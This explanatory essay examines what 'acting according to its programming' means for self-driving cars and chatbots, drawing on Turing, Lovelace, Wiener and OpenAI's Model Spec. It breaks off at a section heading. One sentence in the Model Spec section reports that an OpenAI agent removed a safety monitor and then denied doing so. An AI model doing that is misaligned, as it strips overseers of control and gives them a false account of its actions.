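# Whether self-driving cars and language models merely act according to their programming

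## What people write and what training produces

Self-driving cars and chatbots run on software that combines instructions written by people with neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numbers were set by automatic adjustment to data. A self-driving car turns sensor signals into steering, braking and acceleration. A chatbot is a conversation program built around a language model, a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. When one of these systems does something unexpected, people often say it "only followed its programming". Whether they are right depends on what counts as programming, and therefore on which parts of the system people wrote.

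Late on 27 June 2026, a Waymo autonomous taxi collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into...*, reports that the taxi was leaving a queue of traffic to turn right into a side street while the motorbike came from the opposite direction. If the driving software started that turn, a bystander might say that the car only followed its programming. Someone might say the same of a chatbot that tells a user it is safe to mix bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which in fact produces toxic gas. An engineer who searched the code of either system would almost certainly find no line that calls for a right turn at that moment or recommends the mixture.

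### The ingredients

Source code means the instructions that people, or tools they direct, write out for a computer to execute. Parameters, which engineers also call weights, are the stored numbers in a neural network that determine its outputs. Training is the automatic adjustment of those parameters so that the outputs score better on chosen data or rewards, a reward being a number that rates an output. People supply a good deal besides source code:

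| What people supply | Language model | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code that cuts text into pieces, runs the network and picks each next piece | Code that reads the sensors, runs the networks and passes commands to steering and brakes |
| Network design | Number and size of the layers | Which sensors feed the network, and what form its output takes |
| Training objective | Give high probability to the piece of text that really came next | Stay close to the path that a recorded driver took |
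| Data | Books, web pages, sample conversations | Recorded drives, simulated scenes |
| Rewards | Scores for whole replies | Credit for progress, penalties for collisions |
| Standing instructions | A system prompt: text that an operator gives the model before the user's message | A route, a map, a choice of driving style |
| Hand-written safety rules | Filters that block certain requests or replies | Limits that a planned path must respect |

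Developers have a looser connection to the training data they supply than to the code they write. The person who published a web page about bathroom cleaning in 2011 did not have a chatbot in mind, and the developers who later collected it with billions of other pages probably never read it.

Training sets a network's parameters and leaves its source code unchanged. Before training, the parameters are random numbers and a language model produces gibberish; afterwards, it produces fluent prose. Everyday usage blurs the distinction between code and parameters. For instance, the summary of American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) calls the result of training "programming" and describes it as still something of a mystery to engineers.

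### One parameter and two data points

A very small example shows how a number can enter a system without anyone writing it. Take the formula y = w × x, with one input x, one output y and one parameter w. People supply the formula, two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 3), and an objective, which is to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For any given w that sum is

(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²

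The point (1, 2) alone would give w = 2, and the point (2, 3) alone would give w = 1.5, so no single value fits both. The sum of squared errors is smallest where its slope, 10w − 16, equals zero, which is at w = 1.6. The sum there is 0.2, compared with 1 at w = 2 and 0.25 at w = 1.5.

For large networks nobody can solve such an equation directly, so the training code takes small steps downhill, a method called gradient descent. With a single parameter w that starts at 0, the code repeatedly computes the slope and moves w against it by 0.05 times its size. The parameter goes through 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55, and each step halves the remaining distance to 1.6. The instruction for this is one line of code, which does not contain the number 1.6.

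Even so, choices that people made completely determine the result. If they minimize the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors, the same two points give w = 1.5. If they keep the squared errors but add a second parameter, y = w × x + b, training on the same data gives w = 1 and b = 1, a line that passes through both points exactly.

With one parameter, the full explanation fits on one line: w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 8/5. Deployed networks have no explanation this short. Tesla released version 15 of its driving software, FSD, in the United States in November 2026. 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the network has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion. The figure comes from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI.

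### How a language model produces a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. Hand-written code cuts the text so far into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each. The layers of the network then combine these lists. In every layer, multiplications by the parameters mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, and at the end stands one score for every token in the vocabulary. Code converts the scores s into probabilities p with the formula

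pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

Suppose the reply about the cleaners so far reads "Mixing them is", and only three continuations matter: "dangerous" with a score of 2, "safe" with 1 and "fine" with 0. The formula gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so about one reply in three goes wrong even though the right word has the highest score. Developers can change these odds without changing any parameters, because the code first divides every score by a number they choose, called the temperature. The figures above assume a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of "dangerous" rises to 87 per cent. Bad advice can therefore result partly from the parameters, partly from a setting and partly from a random draw.

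The scores come from training. In the longest stage, code runs the model over an enormous body of text and computes a penalty at each position, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the training text continues with "dangerous" and 1.41 if it continues with "safe". The code adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average penalty over the whole body of text. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, and after that with rewards. In the reward stage, the model itself generates several replies to one question. Human raters, a second network or an automatic check then score the replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable, including any with errors that the raters overlooked.

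An operator can write a plain-English instruction in the system prompt, such as "Never advise mixing cleaning products." The computer processes this instruction as more tokens rather than executing it like source code, even though writing it resembles traditional programming. The added tokens shift the scores by an amount that depends on the parameters, which makes the bad reply less likely but doesn't rule it out. A filter in source code that blocks every reply containing both "bleach" and "ammonia" would rule it out, but it would also block every warning against mixing them.

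### How a driving system produces a path

Driving software usually produces a path, a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds, which further code converts into steering and pedal commands. The software can generate this path in two broad ways.

A modular driving system has separate parts for perceiving, predicting and planning, some learned and some hand-written. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the classical form as learned perception followed by rule-based planning. On the Old Kent Road, such a system might have worked like this (the figures are invented). The perception part reports a motorbike 40 metres away, travelling at 12 metres per second. The prediction part computes that it will reach the junction in 3.3 seconds. The planner has a rule against crossing a lane unless the gap is at least 6 seconds, so the car waits. If the car had turned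 anyway, engineers could have read what each part passed to the next. If the perception part had reported 100 metres instead of 40, the predicted gap would have been 8.3 seconds. The rule would then have worked as written, and the fault would lie in the learned perception part.

An end-to-end driving model is one learned network that turns sensor input into a planned path or steering commands. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small one for research and set out its steps:

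1. The inputs are one image from a front camera, the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight on).
2. A vision network converts the image into many lists of numbers, one for each patch of the picture.
3. The recent motion and the route command become one further list, 384 numbers long, and four layers mix information from the image into it.
4. From the resulting list the network generates a set of candidate paths, each a sequence of speeds and turning rates.
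5. A kinematic formula, the textbook relation between speed, turning and position, works out where each candidate would take the car.
6. Another part of the network gives every candidate a cost, and the code selects the cheapest.

The researchers trained this model on 250,000 driving samples, and on scenes outside the training set its paths were on average 1.40 metres from the recorded ones. Besides the training procedure, people wrote the kinematic formula and the rule that selects the candidate path with the lowest penalty. The design has no rule about gaps in traffic, and no list of road users with distances and speeds that an engineer could check afterwards. Motzkus and Bernhard write that without clear interfaces between parts, engineers look for errors by changing the data and retraining, "guided mainly by best guesses".

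Imitation learning trains such models to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded drives. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. Motzkus and Bernhard also describe a method in between, which scores alternative paths on recorded scenes. The score rewards resemblance to the human path and progress along the route, and penalises collisions, leaving the drivable area and ignoring traffic lights. People write the scoring formula and balance its terms, but they don't write down how long a gap in traffic the car should accept. A heavy collision penalty and a small reward for progress will tend to produce a car that waits at the junction, while the opposite balance will produce one that accepts shorter gaps.

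Tesla gave up readable rules because, it argues, many driving decisions are hard to write as rules. Elluswamy made this case in a post on 25 October 2025, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025). A personal blog, *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, reproduces the central passage. "Codifying human values is incredibly difficult", Elluswamy wrote, and learning them from data is easier. His example is a road with a large puddle, where the car can drive through the water or swing into the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is normally a bad idea, but here the view is clear and no car is coming. A human driver can decide at a glance, but a programmer would struggle to write down how much water justifies how much risk. The blogger objects that imitation can pick up the wrong pattern. Human drivers brake when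 the brake lights ahead come on, often because a traffic signal further on has turned red, and a network trained on their behaviour may learn to brake for the brake lights alone. Both points seem sound, and they are compatible, since training can capture patterns that nobody wanted as well as judgements that nobody managed to write down.

### What the companies deploy

Waymo's cars run a large learned system and a separate layer that checks its output. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar signals for quick reactions. A second network, whose training drew on Google's Gemini model, handles images and language and provides signals about rare situations, such as a burning vehicle in an otherwise free lane. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the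 car's path. Engineers train these components jointly, as in an end-to-end model, but the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, as a modular one would. These let an onboard validation layer verify each proposed path.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that layer compares every path with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning among its techniques, so training shaped at least part of how it checks paths against the limits people specified. The rest of the system has moved further from hand-written design. Waymo used to run separate specialised modules for pedestrians, for tracking cars and for traffic lights, but has merged them into fewer, larger networks so that data rather than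 "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant.

Waymo chooses on principle not to rely on a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the firms taking the end-to-end approach, and notes that the standards Waymo wants would also favour the company with the longest record of testing. Thirumalai's remark is stronger evidence about what Waymo found in its own trials than about what a rival's network can do.

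In January 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code with one neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, according to the release notes cited in 42HOW's *End-to-End*. Version 14.3, released in April 2026, has an upgraded reinforcement learning stage for rare cases, according to a company summary reposted by MyToken. The version 15 release notes announce improvements to "every part of the end-to-end driving network", as quoted in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026).

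Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the same release slows the car for speed cameras and stores the driver's preference if the driver overrides this twice at the same camera. It also has a bicycle rack mode that switches off automatic parking and the backup warnings. Such regular behaviour most likely comes from ordinary source code around the network, however the driving itself is labelled.

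Wayve sells its software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that the company wants one large model it can adapt quickly to each customer's vehicles, because a separate network for every application would overload the company. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports a production agreement that should bring the system into Mercedes cars within two years. Mercedes would then have written little of what determines how those cars drive.

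The chipmaker Nvidia offers carmakers another mixture. 日経ビジネス電子版's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) covers a Japanese industry summit in September 2026, where an Nvidia product director described two systems running side by side in the car, a classical one and a learned one that reasons in steps. Each produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. The learned system is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and a path.

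Distillation makes the link between human choices and a car's behaviour even less direct. Engineers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, so the small network's parameters derive from the large network's behaviour and only indirectly from human driving. Waymo does this because its biggest models are too slow for a moving vehicle. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a "v14 lite" that carries the driving behaviour of newer cars over to older hardware.

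The other practice is training on data that the system helped to produce. Waymo used to rely heavily on human driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than manually. A learned "critic" flags poor driving in the records, and the company generates better alternatives to train on. The driving software also covers billions of miles in virtual worlds. A generative model produces some of the camera and lidar images in those worlds (Waymo, 2026). If the taxi on the Old Kent Road did start its turn too early, it's possible that no human driver in the data ever did the same.

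### Three questions about any action

Tracing an action means finding the design choice, training data or internal mechanism that explains it. These are separate questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

*Which design choice explains it?* For the fitted line, w is 1.6 rather than 1.5 because the fit minimizes squared errors instead of absolute ones. For the taxi, candidates include the weight of the collision penalty and a limit in the validation layer. For the chatbot, they include the temperature, the system prompt and the guidance that raters received. Engineers can test a candidate by changing it and running the system again. This takes seconds for a temperature setting, but may take weeks and a lot of money if the change requires new training.

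*Which training data explain it?* In the fit, the value 1.6 is a weighted average of 2 and 1.5. The weights are the squares of x, so the point (2, 3) counts four times as much as the point (1, 2). With billions of parameters and examples, nobody can see each example's share directly, and researchers have to estimate it. The advice about bleach might come from a handful of careless web pages, or it might equally come from thousands of conversations on other subjects in which reassuring replies earned high rewards.

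*Which internal mechanism explains it?* The answer depends only on what the finished network computes between input and output, not on how its parameters were set. For the fitted line, the whole mechanism is multiplication by 1.6. For the taxi, an investigator would need to find out whether anything in the network's internal activity corresponded to the motorbike. If nothing did, the network failed to detect it. If something did and the turn was still scored as the best path, the problem was in how the network weighed the hazard, and better cameras would not have helped.

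## Four meanings of "according to its programming"

Someone who says that the taxi on the Old Kent Road "only followed its programming" might mean that a computer was running code, that a programmer had written a rule for such turns, that Waymo wanted the car to turn, or that training had made it turn. Any of these can be true while others are false, and each takes different evidence to check.

### The definitions

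In the execution meaning, an action follows the programming if every step leading to it was the running of code. This includes the actions of neural networks, because ordinary code carries out their multiplications and reads their parameters as data. An action does not follow the programming in this meaning if one of the steps was something else, such as a memory chip flipping a digit, a brake valve sticking or a safety driver grabbing the wheel. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, distinguished "errors of functioning", which are mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine in perfect order puts out a false statement. The chatbot's advice about bleach is an error of conclusion, so it follows the programming in the execution meaning.

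Under the instruction meaning, a system acts according to its programming if someone wrote an instruction calling for the behaviour. An instruction calls for an action if a reader could work out the action from the instruction and a full description of the situation, without the trained parameters, even if the calculation were very long. A rule to wait unless the gap is at least 6 seconds passes this test. "Choose the path with the lowest cost" fails it, because the costs come from the parameters. Under a looser test, that rule would call for every path a driving network selects, including the bad ones, and everything a computer does would count as following an instruction. Instructions in plain English also count. If a system prompt contains "Reply only in French" and the chatbot replies in French, someone wrote an instruction calling for that, even though the reply also needed a trained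 network.

In the intention meaning, a system acts according to its programming if it does what its makers wanted. It does not if they would have rejected the behaviour had someone described it and the situation to them beforehand. Often there is no clear answer, because the makers may have wanted a general result without having a view on the particular action, or they may have disagreed. The evidence comes from design documents, test criteria and the makers' testimony, and reading the code helps little.

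The training meaning requires that the behaviour result from a training process the makers set up. It is false of any system that was never trained, and of any action that hand-written code would have forced whatever the parameters were, such as a refusal by a keyword filter. It is at least partly false if someone other than the makers did the relevant training, for example when a company downloads a published language model and trains it further on its own conversations. Otherwise the condition is easy to meet, because nearly everything a trained network does depends on its parameters. The training meaning is therefore true even of behaviour that the makers tried to train away, as well as behaviour they rewarded.

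### Six cases

| Case | Execution | Instruction | Intention | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical thermostat switches the heating on at 18 °C | No: a metal strip bends, and no code runs | No | Yes | No |
| A hand-written rule stops a car at a red light | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though a trained network may have detected the light |
| A bug: a programmer types 0.6 seconds instead of 6, and the car crosses a 3-second gap | Yes | Yes, by mistake | No | No |
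| A hand-written chess program beats its author | Yes | Yes, though the author could never finish the calculation | Yes for the win; no view on the single moves | No |
| A driving network changes lane to pass a slow lorry | Yes | No | Probably, if the change was safe | Yes |
| A chatbot says that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The thermostat is programmed only in the sense that it does what its makers wanted. A digital thermostat that switches at the same temperature behaves identically from the outside, but it runs code with a written rule in it, so it would have a yes in the first three columns.

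The bug and the bleach advice are both unwanted, but they need different repairs. A programmer who finds 0.6 in the source code can replace it with 6, and the car will wait. A language model has no line of code that produces the advice, so its developers have to change the training, add an instruction or install a filter, and then test whether the model still gives the advice.

The chess entry assumes an old-style program, which looks several moves ahead and rates each resulting position by a formula, such as nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. Its author could follow the same steps with pencil, paper and unlimited time and arrive at the same move. If the program had learned its formula from games, the instruction column would change to no and the training column to yes, even if both programs played the same move.

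Trained driving networks also stop at red lights, without any written rule. Turing, writing about people, distinguished "rules of conduct" from "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts a person can consciously act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are regularities, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A trained network's stopping is a law of behaviour, which engineers discover by testing. Turing thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality. A faulty signal might show red and green together, and even stopping, which seems safe, could cause some further difficulty. If the programmers forgot that case, a hand-written planner will do whatever its remaining rules imply, whereas engineers can't tell by inspecting a trained network what it will do.

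### Lovelace and the missing "only"

The mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known early version of the claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything. It can do whatever we know ..." Its orders would have been sequences of operations on punched cards, so the second sentence mainly concerns the instruction meaning.

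Taken literally, it means that the engine can do anything we know how to order it to do. The popular version is the converse, that if a machine does something, we must have known how to order it. Neither claim follows from the other. The engine might do everything we know how to order and other things too, just as a shop that stocks every book in print may also sell umbrellas.

Turing cited the view that a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do", and pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's own statement does not contain the word "only". Mark Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, calls this suggestion "shabby" in *No Ghost in the Machine*, because Turing himself had paraphrased Lovelace in the same article as stating that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. According to Halpern, she meant that computers can do everything we know how to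 order them to do, and nothing else.

Halpern is probably right about what Lovelace meant. She had just denied that the engine originates anything, and she went on to deny it any "power of anticipating" mathematical truths. But she was describing one machine. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark did not rule out equipment that might "think for itself", and that she had no evidence of any. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate something, a suitable program would let the engine do the same. Saying that the engine can do only what we know how to order it to do therefore means saying the same of every digital computer, and nobody in 1843 was in a position to assert that.

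Whether the "only" is true depends on what counts as the order. Engineers know how to order a training run, but they do not know how to write down the steps for recognising a motorbike in a camera image well enough for traffic, and trained networks recognise motorbikes anyway. Halpern's account of machine learning runs into this difficulty. He writes that robots will do "exactly what we have told them to do", but also that a computer can learn to recognise cats without anyone telling it how. His cat recogniser might even rely on something nobody told it to look at, such as a single pixel in the upper right corner that happened to be on in every cat picture. Elsewhere he claims more carefully that a robot acts as it does because its program caused the action, "whether or not the programmer intended it". This is the execution meaning, and the cat recogniser is consistent with it.

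### Surprise as a test

Turing first replied to Lovelace that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency". He explained that he did his calculations in a hurry and made assumptions, for instance that two voltages were equal, which he had forgotten by the time the experiment was over. He expected critics to answer that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a person or a book. He blamed the view that machines cannot surprise people on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

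Turing is right that it is a fallacy to assume that knowing a fact means knowing all its consequences. The author of a chess program can know the rules and the position without knowing the program's next move. But Turing's explanation of his own surprises supports the critics, because a surprise that more arithmetic would have prevented is evidence about the observer. He was surprised because he had skipped some calculations, and with more care he would have predicted the same machine correctly.

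Lovelace had allowed for such surprises. She wrote in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had yet worked out, provided people knew the series of operations. People might even invent arbitrary laws and obtain "results which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected this to have little practical use.

Turing also gave a stronger example than his own haste, a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the next one. More care would not have helped an outsider, but anyone with the program could have worked out every answer by following its steps. The instruction meaning can therefore be completely true of behaviour that no outsider can predict.

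Halpern doubts that surprise is evidence of anything. A magician announces that an elephant will vanish behind a curtain. The audience is surprised if it vanishes, surprised in another way if the curtain opens and the elephant is still there, and surprised again if it then disappears as they watch.

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing changed the subject when he replaced the question of whether computers can originate anything with the question of whether they can surprise us. Her example, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), is "move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that had learned the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. The general public was surprised that a computer could surprise experts, but not by the move itself.

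Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, separates trivial surprise, which is any failure to anticipate something, from "wonder", which makes people question how they understand the world. She does not count move 37 as original because it required only "operational autonomy", like that of a pupil who has mastered long division, whereas originality requires the ability to interpret and rework shared expectations. An action can fall short of this demanding standard even if nobody wrote an instruction for it, and by the stricter test above, nobody wrote one for move 37.

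Whether an action surprises people does not show whether someone programmed it. The programmer who mistyped 0.6 is surprised by the result, despite having written the instruction that caused it. Nobody is surprised when a trained network stops at a red light, although no written rule made it stop. Surprise is more useful as a reason to investigate. If an action surprises the people who know a system best, they may not have wanted it.

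### Learning as a reply

Turing described ordinary programming much as people still picture it. The programmer asks someone how they do a task and translates the answer into a table of instructions. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at this rate sixty people might take fifty years to write a program that could pass for a human in conversation. He proposed writing a simple "child machine" instead and teaching it.

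Turing's teaching method resembles today's reinforcement learning. He wanted a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He taught one such machine "a few things", but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that these signals carry little information, because their number limits how much the pupil can learn from them. The teacher would therefore need a second channel, such as orders in a symbolic language. For language models, the text they learn to continue is such a channel.

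Turing argued that a machine can learn even though fixed rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, because learning changes other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind". In a modern system, the training code stays fixed and the parameters change. Turing also predicted that a learning machine's teacher would be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

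This reply is much better than the one from surprise, because it concerns how the behaviour came about and doesn't depend on who is watching. It refutes the claim that someone must have written an instruction for whatever a machine does, but not the training meaning, which defenders of Lovelace usually fall back on. Fung's student essay *Against Machine Originality* (2025) argues that because people choose ChatGPT's design, data and feedback, whatever it learns is an extension of human design. Fung considers the objection that parents and teachers also choose much of what a child learns, and answers that children can revise their own goals, while people fix in advance what counts as a better ChatGPT reply.

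Fung is right that the outputs depend on what people supplied, but the essay goes too far in calling this dependence "deliberate human instruction". Developers who collected a web page without reading it did not instruct the model to repeat the page's mistakes. The contrast with children may matter for originality, but it does not show that data are instructions.

### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 a similar disagreement broke out in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried about machines that learn. He warned in the subtitle that they might develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers could follow. Automatic programming, he wrote, takes from designers and operators "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions (quoted in the LessWrong post *Norbert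 Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). This mattered to him because people might have to step in while the machine was running, and could do so in time only if they saw the trouble coming.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did, replied that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his answer. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

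People "put in" the 1.6 of the fitted line in the sense that what they supplied determines it. In another sense they did not put it in, because they could supply everything that determines the number without ever knowing it. Samuel needs only the first sense to rule out magic, but he would need the second to answer Wiener, who asked whether the programmers know what their machine is going to do.

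The phrase "subsidiary intentions" is harder to defend. Someone who intends to make tea also intends to boil water, because boiling water serves that purpose. A driving network's tendency to brake for brake lights alone may follow from rules its programmers specified, but it serves no purpose of theirs. If it counted as their intention just because it resulted from what they did, bugs would count as intentional too.

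Samuel's main point and Wiener's are compatible, since a machine can be running code at every step even when its designers have lost track of the steps. But Samuel never accepted Wiener's worry. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called another of Wiener's papers largely "level-headed", noted that Wiener saw no great harm in computers there, and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

### What randomness changes

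A chatbot draws each piece of text at random, but this need not be a departure from its programming, because a program can include instructions to make random choices. Turing had already described computers with "a random element", whose instructions include throwing a die, or some electronic equivalent, and storing the result. Some people said such machines had free will, a phrase he declined to use. He added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would look much the same.

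To make a chatbot's draw, code generates a number between 0 and 1, then goes down the list of tokens and adds up their probabilities until the total passes that number. The result depends on the temperature, because the temperature changes the probabilities. In the example about cleaners, suppose the random number is 0.80:

| Temperature | "dangerous" | "safe" | "fine" | Word drawn at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
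| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | "safe" |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | "dangerous" |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% | "dangerous" |

At a temperature of 1, "dangerous" covers the range from 0 to 0.665 and "safe" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a random number of 0.80 selects "safe", the wrong word. At a temperature of 0.5, "dangerous" extends to 0.867, so the same number selects the right word. Over a thousand draws, the three settings would give about 335, 133 and 18 wrong answers. A formula usually generates the random number from a stored value called the seed, so engineers who have kept the seed and can reproduce the scores can repeat the draw exactly.

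At a temperature of zero the code would have to divide the scores by zero, so it makes an exception and takes the token with the highest score. Identical prompts should then produce identical replies, but sometimes they don't, often because of rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Servers process requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which the chips add the terms. The scores then differ slightly between runs. If two tokens are almost tied, which one scores higher can change, and the rest of the reply may differ too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

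A self-driving car can also make different choices at the same junction. A driving network that always selects the best-scoring path doesn't sample at random, but two approaches to the junction never produce exactly the same camera image. If waiting and turning score almost the same, a small change in the light can change which one the network selects.

None of this affects the execution meaning, since code makes the draw and does the rounding. Randomness does limit the training meaning, which can explain why "safe" had a probability of 24.5 per cent but not why the word appeared in this reply and not in the next. The developers chose a temperature of 1 to get some variety of wording and accepted the errors that came with it, probably without knowing how many there would be. An investigator who has only one bad reply should run the same prompt many times before looking for a cause, because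 a mistake that occurs in one reply out of three may well have a different explanation from one that occurs in one out of fifty.

### A written statement of what the makers want

Makers' intentions are often hard to establish, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes many of its own in a document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version drops most of the style rules and leaves most of the others as defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the document "our public description of how we want our models to behave", which closely matches the intention meaning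 of "according to its programming".

Editing OpenAI's Model Spec does not change any parameters in a model that is already running. A new version can affect behaviour only if the company uses it in training or in the instructions a model receives, and only as far as those methods work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says its primary audience is people, not the model. One purpose is to help them tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

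OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec shows how the specification can change independently of a model's parameters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on loving humanity and being curious, which had filled whole sections and the company treated as a matter of style. A flat, incurious reply might have fallen short of the old text but be acceptable under the new one, even if the same parameters produced it both times.

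In the March article, OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from the Spec. It writes the Spec for up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. No training covers every situation users will bring up. Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, as in the brake lights example. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already stated that the models did "not yet fully reflect" it, and Constantin reports the same admission for the October version. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, though the agent presumably ran its code correctly throughout.

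Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) measured the gap for earlier OpenAI models, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the version then in force. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Only a reply with one haiku complies. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. Part of the rise is because the older models were trained before some of the rules existed. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such cases occur. Still, every model departed from the written text in more than a tenth of the conversations,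 though these were simple, everyday requests with no tricks.

In the October text, OpenAI also asks for more than obedience to instructions. It writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which "follows instructions only literally" fails where people most need it, in cases they did not fully anticipate. It also objects to a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI therefore wants its models to raise problems that nobody told them to look for. A model that warns a user about a consequence neither the user nor any developer had thought of is acting according to its programming in the intention sense but not in the instruction sense, whereas a program with a bug does the reverse.

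## Tracing an action to training data

The chatbot's advice about bleach follows its programming in the sense that it results from training, but this does not identify the documents that led to it. Training data attribution methods score how much each training example contributed to an output. With reliable scores, developers could remove the documents behind a dangerous reply. They could also pay the people whose work a model draws on, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026).

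### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct method is to delete one training example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. The change in an output is called the leave-one-out effect of that example.

For the line fitted to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), removing the first point lowers w from 1.6 to 1.5 and removing the second raises it to 2, so the leave-one-out effects on w are −0.1 and +0.4. The effect on an output also depends on the input. For x = 3, the fitted line gives 4.8, which would fall by 0.3 without the first point and rise by 1.2 without the second.

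Measuring each document's effect on a language model by retraining without that document would take one complete training run per document, and the results might still mislead. Two runs on identical data can produce different models if the random starting numbers or the order of the documents differ, and this variation can hide the effect of removing a single document. Sindlinger and colleagues note that these leave-one-out effects are very sensitive to such randomness.

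### The influence function

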